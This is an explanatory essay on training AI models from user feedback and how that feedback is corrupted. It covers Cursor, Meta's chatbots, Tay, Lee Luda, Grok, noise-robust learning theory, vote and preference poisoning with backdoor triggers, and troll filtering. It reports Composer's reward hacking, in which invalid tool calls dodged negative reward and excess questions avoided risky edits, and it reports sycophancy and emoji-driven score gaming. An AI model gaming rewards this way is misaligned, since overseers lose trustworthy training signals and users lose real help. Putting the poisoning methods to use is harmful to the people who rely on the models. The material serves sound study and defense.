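*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains an autocomplete model at Tencent Cloud on the code programmers end up with after it makes a suggestion. When the model makes a suggestion, the system notes the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it records the code now between those two points. A second model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the autocomplete model trains on the result. If the programmer accepted a faulty line and then repaired it, the model learns the repaired version. After training, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement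 carried over to users outside the company.

Even simple accept-or-reject data can help. Jackson and colleagues explain how they trained Cursor's autocomplete model with rewards like these: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The reward they actually used was more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing far fewer that they didn't want.

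Cursor applies the same idea to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, which it can retrain and release every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which might account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Still, code that users keep in a working project is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, although that code can contain security flaws.

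### Do users expose a model's tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers describe two ways of cheating that Composer learned.

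One involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

Composer's other trick was to ask questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and without a fix Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor changed the reward to keep the editing rate stable. The autocomplete model also earns zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted that model to hold back, whereas an assistant asked to fix a bug shouldn't be able to avoid a penalty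 by not trying.

These cases give little support to the argument. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring, and it doesn't credit users with exposing the broken calls either. Jackson and colleagues also write that raising the reward improves the model "by definition" if the reward captures what users want, but both tricks arose because the reward didn't capture that.

Users can expose tricks that get in their way. For example, an assistant that keeps asking questions would eventually annoy people. Users are much less likely to object to tricks they enjoy or can't see, such as flattery or a false report that a booking went through. The GPT-4o episode fits both points. The small group in the A/B test liked the sycophantic model, but within days of the full release, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from how the model was being used, including users' feedback.

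### Hearts, goodbyes and Meta's two approaches

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment with Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI. Users put a heart on about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on paid annotators' judgments.

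They had some reason to trust hearts. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, though people who like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million requests from users:

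| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages that say "bye" are twice as likely as others to get one. Training on hearts therefore encouraged goodbyes. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

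The 16% drop in the helpfulness score is substantial, though Han and colleagues conclude that their method largely maintains helpfulness and safety. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages, and it is weak evidence about the great majority of users, who never react.

A second Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They ended up using only continuation and the thumbs-up, and dropped the heart that Han and colleagues had chosen. They used these two signals only to help rank candidate answers when choosing examples for the model to imitate, not as a direct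 reward in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to answer at length instead of asking.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying "thank you" or "good night".
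- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can influence the predicted score more than the answer does.

The team became even more careful after version 12. Their reward model rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, far more often than usual, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from inside the company. The model had learned features that raised its scores on user conversations, including heavy use of emojis. In an A/B test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

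Using reactions only to choose examples limits how far the model can exploit them. In the best-of-N example above, picking from four answers raised agreement from 20% to 26%, while picking from 64 raised it to 78%. But the effect can accumulate over repeated rounds, and Han and colleagues also picked from only four answers at a time. Annotators' judgments dominated the ranking in CharacterFlywheel, which probably matters more.

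Neither project measured whether people were better off. CharacterFlywheel's stated goal is engagement, which rose in seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public. Its safeguards address reactions that poorly reflect what users like, but they would not protect users who like things that harm them.

### Learning from what users write next

A message such as "you forgot to label the axis" gives a developer far more information than a thumbs-down does, but it can still be hard to learn from. Liu and colleagues mined feedback from two collections of real chats and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users sometimes praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

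They first tried the simplest approach, raising the probability of answers that drew praise and lowering the probability of answers that drew complaints. Of their two small models, Vicuna scored about the same on the test of short questions and worse on the harder test. Mistral started from much lower scores and improved by more than a trivial amount in three of four comparisons.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had complained about, then trained the small models on the new versions. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini either was given the user's complaint or answered the original request from scratch. Including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered its score on harder questions from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that complaints add preferences that weren't in the request. A model that learns to follow such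 preferences, such as labeling axes when nobody mentioned them, may do better with vague requests and worse with long, precise ones.

The self-distillation method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* compares the model's own probabilities with and without the user's next message, so it doesn't need a stronger model to rewrite anything. If the user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after getting a draft email, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, so training barely changes the model.

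The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations. In one run they used conversations that someone had already filtered for signs of feedback, and in the other a random sample:

| Test | Before training | Filtered chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, judged by a language model | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
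| Hard math and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small but more consistent than those of Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tests, so the method may not fully explain the difference. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model's answers beat the original model's 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match.

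That flexibility is useful for style. But if the woman with the business plan replies "be more encouraging", the same update could make the model less likely to give an honest "no" the next time someone asks. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant follow-ups from ones meant to push the model toward unsafe behavior.

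## Deliberate corruption, from Tay to poisoned ratings

Some users set out to make a chatbot worse. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting tweets that praised Hitler and abused women. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Much of what Tay posted may have involved no learning, although people usually say that trolls taught it to be racist.

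### What Tay may have learned

Microsoft described Tay's learning in two ways. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the company's pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a longer version from Tay's website, promising an experience "more personalized for you". A troll would mainly have spoiled his own conversations if Tay adapted to each person separately, but he could have spoiled other people's too if everyone shared one changing program, as CNN described it.

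The simplest way to get an offensive tweet out of Tay was to tell it to repeat one. CNN reported that Tay would post anything a user wrote after "repeat after me". According to Ingram, Microsoft had designed it to repeat users' statements to engage them, apparently without a filter for slurs. Users can exploit a bot this way even if it doesn't learn from them. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to post passages from *Mein Kampf*.

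CNN reported that some users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. Steering a conversation this way changes the next reply that user gets, but not necessarily the replies other users get.

Tay learned bad behavior only if earlier users' messages changed its replies to later users who hadn't provoked it. We can't tell from the surviving tweets whether this happened. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody had told it to repeat that, but the idea could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay rather than from trolls.

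Tay's account posted both "i love feminism now" and a wish for feminists to die. This is weak evidence that its posts reflected the conversation it was in rather than a lasting change in the program, because a program that learned from everyone could also contradict itself.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a "specific vulnerability" in Tay. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) points out that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. Microsoft did say that it had built in filters and tested Tay with a small group of users.

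Tay's full message logs could show whether its replies to harmless questions from new users got worse over the 16 hours. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of its output was repetition, steering or learning. The distinction matters for prevention because a filter on outgoing tweets would have caught many of the slurs whatever their origin, but would not have stopped the program from learning something subtler.

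### Lee Luda and Grok

The companies' methods are clearer in two later cases. Lee Luda was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released it in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, after it insulted gay and disabled people and revealed what looked like real names and addresses.

Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people who had submitted their private chats to the company's other apps. One of these apps gave couples advice based on how they wrote to each other. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company in April 2021 for using the messages without proper consent. The commission also found that Luda chose its replies from about 100 million stored sentences written by women in their twenties. Luda's training determined which sentence it picked.

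The people who wrote these messages taught Luda without knowing it, and they had no reason to sabotage a chatbot that didn't exist yet. Users could provoke Luda into producing a prejudiced sentence, but someone had already written that sentence to a partner or friend. For a developer who wants a civil chatbot, prejudice in such messages is a systematic error, not an attack.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it said had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI added that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

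Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the instructions behind the incident included "You tell it like it is" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. If xAI's account is right, Grok was copying people at run time and their posts had not changed its weights, so xAI could fix the problem by removing the code and its instructions. Scatter Lab, by contrast, said it would destroy both its database of replies and the model it had trained.

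Outsiders can't check xAI's explanation, and Musk gave a somewhat different one. According to PolitiFact, he wrote the day after the incident that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That suggests a weakness in how the model responded to users as well as in the surrounding code. An earlier response generated by Grok attributed the incident to "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot's explanation of its own failures isn't reliable evidence of their cause.

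### How much dishonesty a learner can absorb

None of these cases shows how much bad data it takes to corrupt a learner. Theorists have studied the worst case, asking what share of the data must be wrong before no method can guarantee a good result. That share depends heavily on who chooses the errors.

Random errors are the easiest to overcome. Suppose raters flip each label independently with probability η. If 70% of answers are good and η is 20%, they will mark 62% as good, because

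observed share = η + (1 − 2η) × true share

A developer who knows η can solve this for the true share. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, uses the same idea to show that any method that relies only on estimated proportions can be adapted to work at any flip rate below one half. The developer doesn't need to know the exact rate, only an upper limit on it, because the algorithm can try many possible values and keep the resulting rule that works best.

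Flipped labels shrink the signal to 1 − 2η of its original size, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2η)². A flip rate of 20% requires about three times as many labels as error-free rating, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 49% requires 2,500 times as many. At 50%, the labels are random, so more data doesn't help.

An attacker who chooses the errors can do far more with far less. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who gets to replace each example with probability η. He can put anything he likes in its place. He knows the correct rule, the distribution of the honest data and the state of the learner, and he has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

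ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 5%, that is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof constructs two possible truths that produce identical data. Suppose a chatbot is learning which messages are friendly, and it has to learn which of two new slang words, "zib" and "vod", is friendly and which is an insult. The friendly word appears in 5% of honest examples of friendly messages, and the insult in 5% of honest examples of hostile ones.

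The attacker controls 4.76% of the examples with each label. He fills his share of the "friendly" examples with the insult and his share of the "hostile" examples with the friendly word. The examples labeled friendly then look like this:

| Message contains | If "zib" is the friendly word | If "vod" is the friendly word |
|---|---|---|
| "zib" | 4.76% (honest) | 4.76% (planted) |
| "vod" | 4.76% (planted) | 4.76% (honest) |
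| neither | 90.48% | 90.48% |

The honest share is 5% of the remaining 95.24%, which is also 4.76%. The learner receives only the numbers, not the notes in brackets, so the two columns look the same. The examples labeled hostile also match. More data would only give the learner a more precise estimate of the same mixture. However it classifies the two words, it will misclassify at least 5% of the friendly messages or 5% of the hostile ones under one of the two truths.

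In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) considered a stronger attacker, who sees the whole honest dataset before choosing which examples to replace. Against this "nasty" noise, no learner can guarantee an error below 2η, where η is the share of examples corrupted.

This is again because the learner can't tell two possibilities apart. Suppose "zib" appears in 10% of all messages and is either always friendly or always an insult. An attacker who can change 5% of the dataset relabels half of those messages. The labels then split evenly in either case, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges every message containing "zib", an error rate of 10%.

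Both limits apply to learners that always give the same answer to the same message. A learner that tossed a coin each time it saw "zib" would be wrong about only 5% of messages under either truth. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much such randomness can help. With 5% of the data corrupted, and enough data overall, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are roughly:

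| Who chooses the errors | Same answer every time | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (independent label flips) | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Malicious attacker | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty attacker | 10% | 7.5% |

The last figure is above 5% because a nasty attacker can also distort how common each kind of message appears to be. Blanc proves that it falls to 5% if the learner has a trustworthy sample of unlabeled messages. A chatbot's developer has plenty of unlabeled messages, but attackers write some of them, so the developer would need to check the sample too.

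Fake accounts that add votes resemble the malicious attacker, because they can't delete other people's feedback. A contractor or intruder who edits stored data resembles the nasty one. The difference can matter a lot for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) construct tasks that a fast algorithm can learn despite malicious noise, but a much smaller share of nasty noise leaves every fast algorithm barely better than guessing. This result depends on a standard assumption in cryptography and applies when the learner has to work for only one known distribution of examples. If the learner has to work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are almost equally hard for fast algorithms.

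These are limits on what a developer can guarantee, not forecasts of what will usually happen, because real attackers rarely know the learner's internal state and what a system learns from real data rarely depends on one disputed word.

### When most of the data is hostile

If attackers supply half or more of the data, a learner may be unable to tell which part is honest. An attacker can copy the honest data but shift it in one direction, which leaves two equally plausible groups that support different answers.

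In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed that learning is often still possible in two steps. The learner first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth (list-decodable learning). It then uses a small set of trusted data to choose among them.

To see why the list can be short, suppose 1,000 people report how many minutes an assistant saved them on a task, and only 200 are honest. The honest answers cluster around 30. Hostile users who answer close to 30 barely change that cluster's average. Those who answer 300 form a separate cluster, which needs about 200 members to look as well supported as the honest one. The 800 hostile users can therefore form at most four such clusters, so the learner ends up with about five candidates.

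With more complicated data, the clusters are much harder to see. The algorithm fits a model to all the data and checks whether it fits as well as it would if everyone were honest. If it doesn't, the algorithm finds the data points most responsible for the poor fit, removes them and fits the model again.

The trusted set can be small because one checked example may rule out many candidates. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing from 1,000 candidates takes only about twice as many examples as choosing from 32.

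This approach needs honest data points that resemble each other. If the 200 honest users saved anywhere from one to 500 minutes, their data points would not form a cluster. Honest differences in taste cause the same problem. The trusted examples must also cover whatever the candidates disagree about. If two candidates differ only in how they describe one company, a trusted set with no examples about that company can't help choose between them.

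Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, apply the idea to paid raters who sort examples into two classes. Suppose 80% of raters are hostile and the honest 20% are right at least 99% of the time. Even if every hostile rater gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets at most 80.2% of the votes, counting honest mistakes, so any answer with more support must be right. When no answer passes that threshold, the algorithm asks a trusted expert and removes the raters who were wrong. Hostile raters must therefore answer correctly or be caught. The number of questions for the expert doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

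When 80% of raters are hostile, Zeng and Shen's guarantee holds only if the honest raters make mistakes less than 1.25% of the time. Judging by how often they agreed, OpenAI's early raters made mistakes about 16% of the time, so the method suits clear factual questions much better than comparisons between chatbot answers.

### One user's votes

The theory above concerns average error, but an attacker may not care about the average. A chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time could still give a false answer whenever someone asks about one particular bank. Poisoning means planting training data to change what a model learns, and researchers have tested whether an attacker can do it with ratings alone.

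In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The attacker used prompts that led the model to state a false claim some of the time, then upvoted the answers that did. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used the result to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They mostly used KTO, a training method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes without needing pairs of answers.

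In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples, which is 200 votes. The false claims then surfaced when other people asked ordinary questions, depending on the subject and the kind of question:

- For an imaginary animal, the model chose the false description over the correct answer 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Before training it did so 5% of the time.
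- For invented financial news, it chose the false headline about 81% of the time, up from 34%.
- When asked to write code that fetched data from a sensitive service, it switched off a security check in 60% of its programs.

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed the attack.

The first two results come from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly answered as it had before, even with up to 40% of the examples poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of answers were false. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Hillel and colleagues report only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, though they call DPO's effects comparable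 to KTO's.

### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 poisoned votes about financial news and 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found the same pattern in the web text that models train on before they learn from ratings. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger made the model produce gibberish in one version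 and switch from English to German in another.

This is consistent with the theory, in which everything depends on the corrupted share, because the share that matters is the share of examples about the disputed point. To mislead a learner about "zib", an attacker only has to outweigh the honest examples that contain "zib". The model learns nothing about "zib" from a million honest ratings of recipes and spreadsheets. If the attacker picks a trigger that no honest user types, he supplies all the relevant data.

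Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions. So obscure subjects are probably easier to poison than popular ones, which many honest users also rate. None of the experiments tests this directly by adding honest votes on the poisoned subject.

### Planted preferences

A supplier of training data has more power than an ordinary user because the supplier can write the answers as well as judge them. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models against such an attacker in *PoisonBench*. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of the pairs in a public dataset of Anthropic's human preference comparisons so that the request ended with a short, ordinary trigger phrase and the preferred answer mentioned a chosen target (Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration). They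 then trained the models with DPO and counted how often new answers mentioned the target.

The trigger raised the rate of mentions, averaged over the four targets, by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 31 points for the model with 7 billion weights, 78 points for the 14-billion model and 54 points for the 32-billion model. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the targets about as often as models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

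Wu, Hong and colleagues got weaker results with a larger share of poisoned pairs in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). They poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the preferred answer took a negative view of AI whenever AI was the subject. After training with DPO, the share of answers to new questions about AI that took this view rose from 1% to 30% in one model and from 1% to 7% in another.

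Yet both models had learned the planted preference. After training, they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preference had little effect because DPO trains a model on the comparison between two answers, not on how likely it is to write either one.

Suppose the model initially gives the attacker's answer a probability of one in a million and the alternative one in 100,000. If training lowers the alternative to one in ten million and leaves the attacker's answer unchanged, the attacker's answer is now ten times as likely as the alternative. But the model is no more likely to write the attacker's answer than before, and will nearly always write something else.

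Training by imitation doesn't have this gap, because it directly raises the probability of the planted answer. When Wu and colleagues used imitation instead, poisoning 2% to 10% of the training examples produced the attacker's behavior in 82% to 100% of new cases. In one task, the models learned to refuse harmless requests for help with preventing self-harm or drug overdoses.

### Why the results differ

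The experiments measured success in different ways, which explains part of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Who wrote the planted answers | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues, imaginary animal | 10% | the model | choice between two given answers | 5% → 51% or 65% |
| Hillel and colleagues, insecure code | 10% | the model | free writing | 60% |
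| Fu and colleagues, mentions of a target | 3% | the attacker | free writing after a trigger phrase | rise of under 1 to 82 points |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | 10% | the attacker | free writing about AI | 1% → 30% and 1% → 7% |
| Wu and colleagues, imitation | 2–10% | the attacker | labels, chosen options or refusals | 82–100% |

Ratings train a model's preferences, which a multiple-choice question tests by having the model pick between two answers. Free writing tests whether the model would produce the answer unprompted. Hillel and colleagues' model often picked the false description of the animal but rarely wrote it, and Wu and colleagues' models preferred the planted answers but seldom gave them.

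Insecure code is the exception among Hillel and colleagues' three subjects, probably because the model could already write it, so training only had to make one familiar line of code more likely than another. The model had to learn something new to describe an imaginary animal, and it also had to overcome its tendency to answer that no such animal exists.

This still doesn't explain why Fu and colleagues sometimes got much larger effects than Wu and colleagues, since both used DPO and measured free writing. A fixed phrase may be easier to learn as a trigger than a whole subject, and mentioning a brand may be easier to learn than taking a negative view.

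Chance and the choice of target also affect the results. Both teams tested versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the trigger raised mentions of Starbucks by 78 points but mentions of Trump by only 2. Wu and colleagues' 7% is within that range. Wu's team also tried only one target with DPO and trained each model once, so their result is weak evidence that poisoned preferences are generally harmless.

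### How far the experiments are from real products

All three teams trained small open models, none with more than 32 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues' setup is the closest to a chatbot with voting buttons, but 200 votes made up a tenth of their training data. In a product that collects a million votes, the same 200 would make up 0.02%. Their finding about numbers and shares suggests this dilution may protect less than it seems, but they didn't test shares below about 1%.

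They also trained the model directly on the attacker's votes, whereas companies often use votes less directly. OpenAI combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other rewards, and Meta's team for chatbot characters used them only to help rank candidate answers. A poisoned vote would have to affect the model despite these steps and any system that detects trolls or caps the influence of a single account. But a real attacker could open many accounts and keep adjusting the prompts until the attack worked.

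The attackers in the other two studies could write the answers that the model learned from. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this, but anyone who publishes a dataset can. Wu and colleagues' poisoned datasets also raised the models' scores on standard tests, which would give developers a reason to use the datasets.

Coding assistants may be easier to poison than the voting experiments suggest, because some learn by imitating the code their users keep. A malicious user could write an insecure line himself and leave it in his project, where it would look the same as one an honest programmer had overlooked.

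## Finding and removing bad teaching

One insecure line in a project is weak evidence about the programmer who left it there, since careful people overlook things too. The evidence is stronger if the same account left ten such lines, or if nine other programmers saw the line and all repaired it. Developers can therefore look for bad teaching by judging the single example, the record of the person who supplied it, or the agreement among several people.

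### Judging examples and judging people

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether it works better to judge individual examples or the users who provide them. They worked at Meta on chatbots that learn from the public, including both helpful users and "trolls" who teach the system badly. They trained a classifier to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones.

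The researchers started from 30,000 correctly labeled messages, a tenth of them unsafe. Crowdworkers had written half the messages to be hard to classify, for example by being abusive without swearing. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 training messages and divided them among imaginary users, about ten messages each. Half the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The standard troll flipped 80% of its labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

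The researchers looked for wrong labels with cross-validation:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels in this one.
3. Compare the predictions with the labels that users gave.

Filtering by example removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. Filtering by user removes everything from users whose labels disagree more often than some threshold. The researchers also combined the two, removing everything from the worst users and only the suspicious labels from everyone else.

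A user's record separates trolls from helpers better than a single label does. If the model's predictions are right 70% of the time, a helper's labels disagree with them 30% of the time, and a standard troll's 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A troll is therefore only about twice as likely as a helper to disagree on any one label. But if the filter removes everyone with at least five disagreements in ten labels, it removes 87% of the trolls and 15% of the helpers.

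The table gives the classifier's error rate on new messages. It averages the rates for safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would score 50%. The last column shows what would happen if the developer knew exactly which labels to remove:

| Other half of the users | No filter | Examples removed | Users removed | Both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
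| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flip 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Send only hard, unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked less well than removing examples against most trolls, because it also threw away the labels that trolls got right. The combination was best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last. Against standard trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

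When everyone was honest, filtering raised the error rate only slightly, from 4% to 5% or 6%. But developers gain less from filtering when few of their users are trolls. If trolls make up 1% of users instead of half, the filter in the calculation above still removes 15% of the helpers, and only about one in 18 of the people it removes is a troll.

### Trolls who make honest labels look wrong

Ju and colleagues call the users in the last row gaslight trolls, and every filter in the table increased the damage they did. If a pool like this one has 100 messages from helpers and 100 from gaslight trolls, about ten of the helpers' messages are unsafe and correctly labeled, while all of the trolls' messages are unsafe but labeled safe. About 91% of the unsafe messages therefore have the wrong label, so a model trained on them may treat the helpers' correct labels as mistakes. The results for the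 filter that judged examples fit this explanation, since only 29% of the examples it removed came from trolls.

The result of filtering whole users is harder to explain. Everything this filter removed came from trolls, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. The researchers suggest this may be partly because nobody supplied correctly labeled examples of hard, unsafe messages. Another possible cause is that they also filtered the 24 messages they used to decide when to stop training, so a misled filter could have distorted that decision.

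A chatbot that learns by imitating its users' messages treats everything they write as a good example unless something marks it as bad.

### What BlenderBot 3's users taught

Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the US public in August 2022, partly to study this problem. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor. The crowdworkers judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

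Ju and colleagues checked this on 527 of the messages. They scored each message with an existing safety classifier, then averaged that score with the scores of the same user's other messages. The average was better at finding poor messages than the message's own score. They did not test whether a chatbot would improve after training on the filtered data.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had more than 227,000 conversations with Meta's chatbot to study. About 30% of participants had been abusive or had tried to provoke the chatbot, but many of them still gave sensible ratings. Crowdworkers approved of only 36% of the answers that these users flagged as off topic, compared with 39% for ordinary users. Their likes were less informative. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the answers these users liked and 77% of those they didn't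 rate, compared with 92% and 85% for ordinary users. Discarding every rating from these users would therefore lose some good teaching.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 94,000 likes and dislikes from users. It agreed with crowdworkers' verdicts 80.7% of the time, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 paid judgments instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The test favors the paid judgments, because crowdworkers supplied both those judgments and the test verdicts, but the results still suggest that a modest amount of checked data can help more than a better filter.

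The new chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, learned to produce answers like those the reward model rated as good and to avoid the others. People judged 94.4% of its answers to be good, up from 85.3%. In an earlier test, training a smaller version to imitate users' messages had made it worse.

### Hidden test questions

A developer can test paid raters directly by mixing gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into their real work. If raters must get at least eight of ten gold questions right, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance.

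This works only while raters can't tell the test questions from the others. OpenAI's early raters could have learned to recognize them by style, and a group of raters can also find them by comparing the questions they were given. Suppose 100 raters each answer 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions and 10 of 50 test questions. On average, each ordinary question goes to one rater and each test question goes to 20. If several members of the group have seen the same question, it is almost certainly a test.

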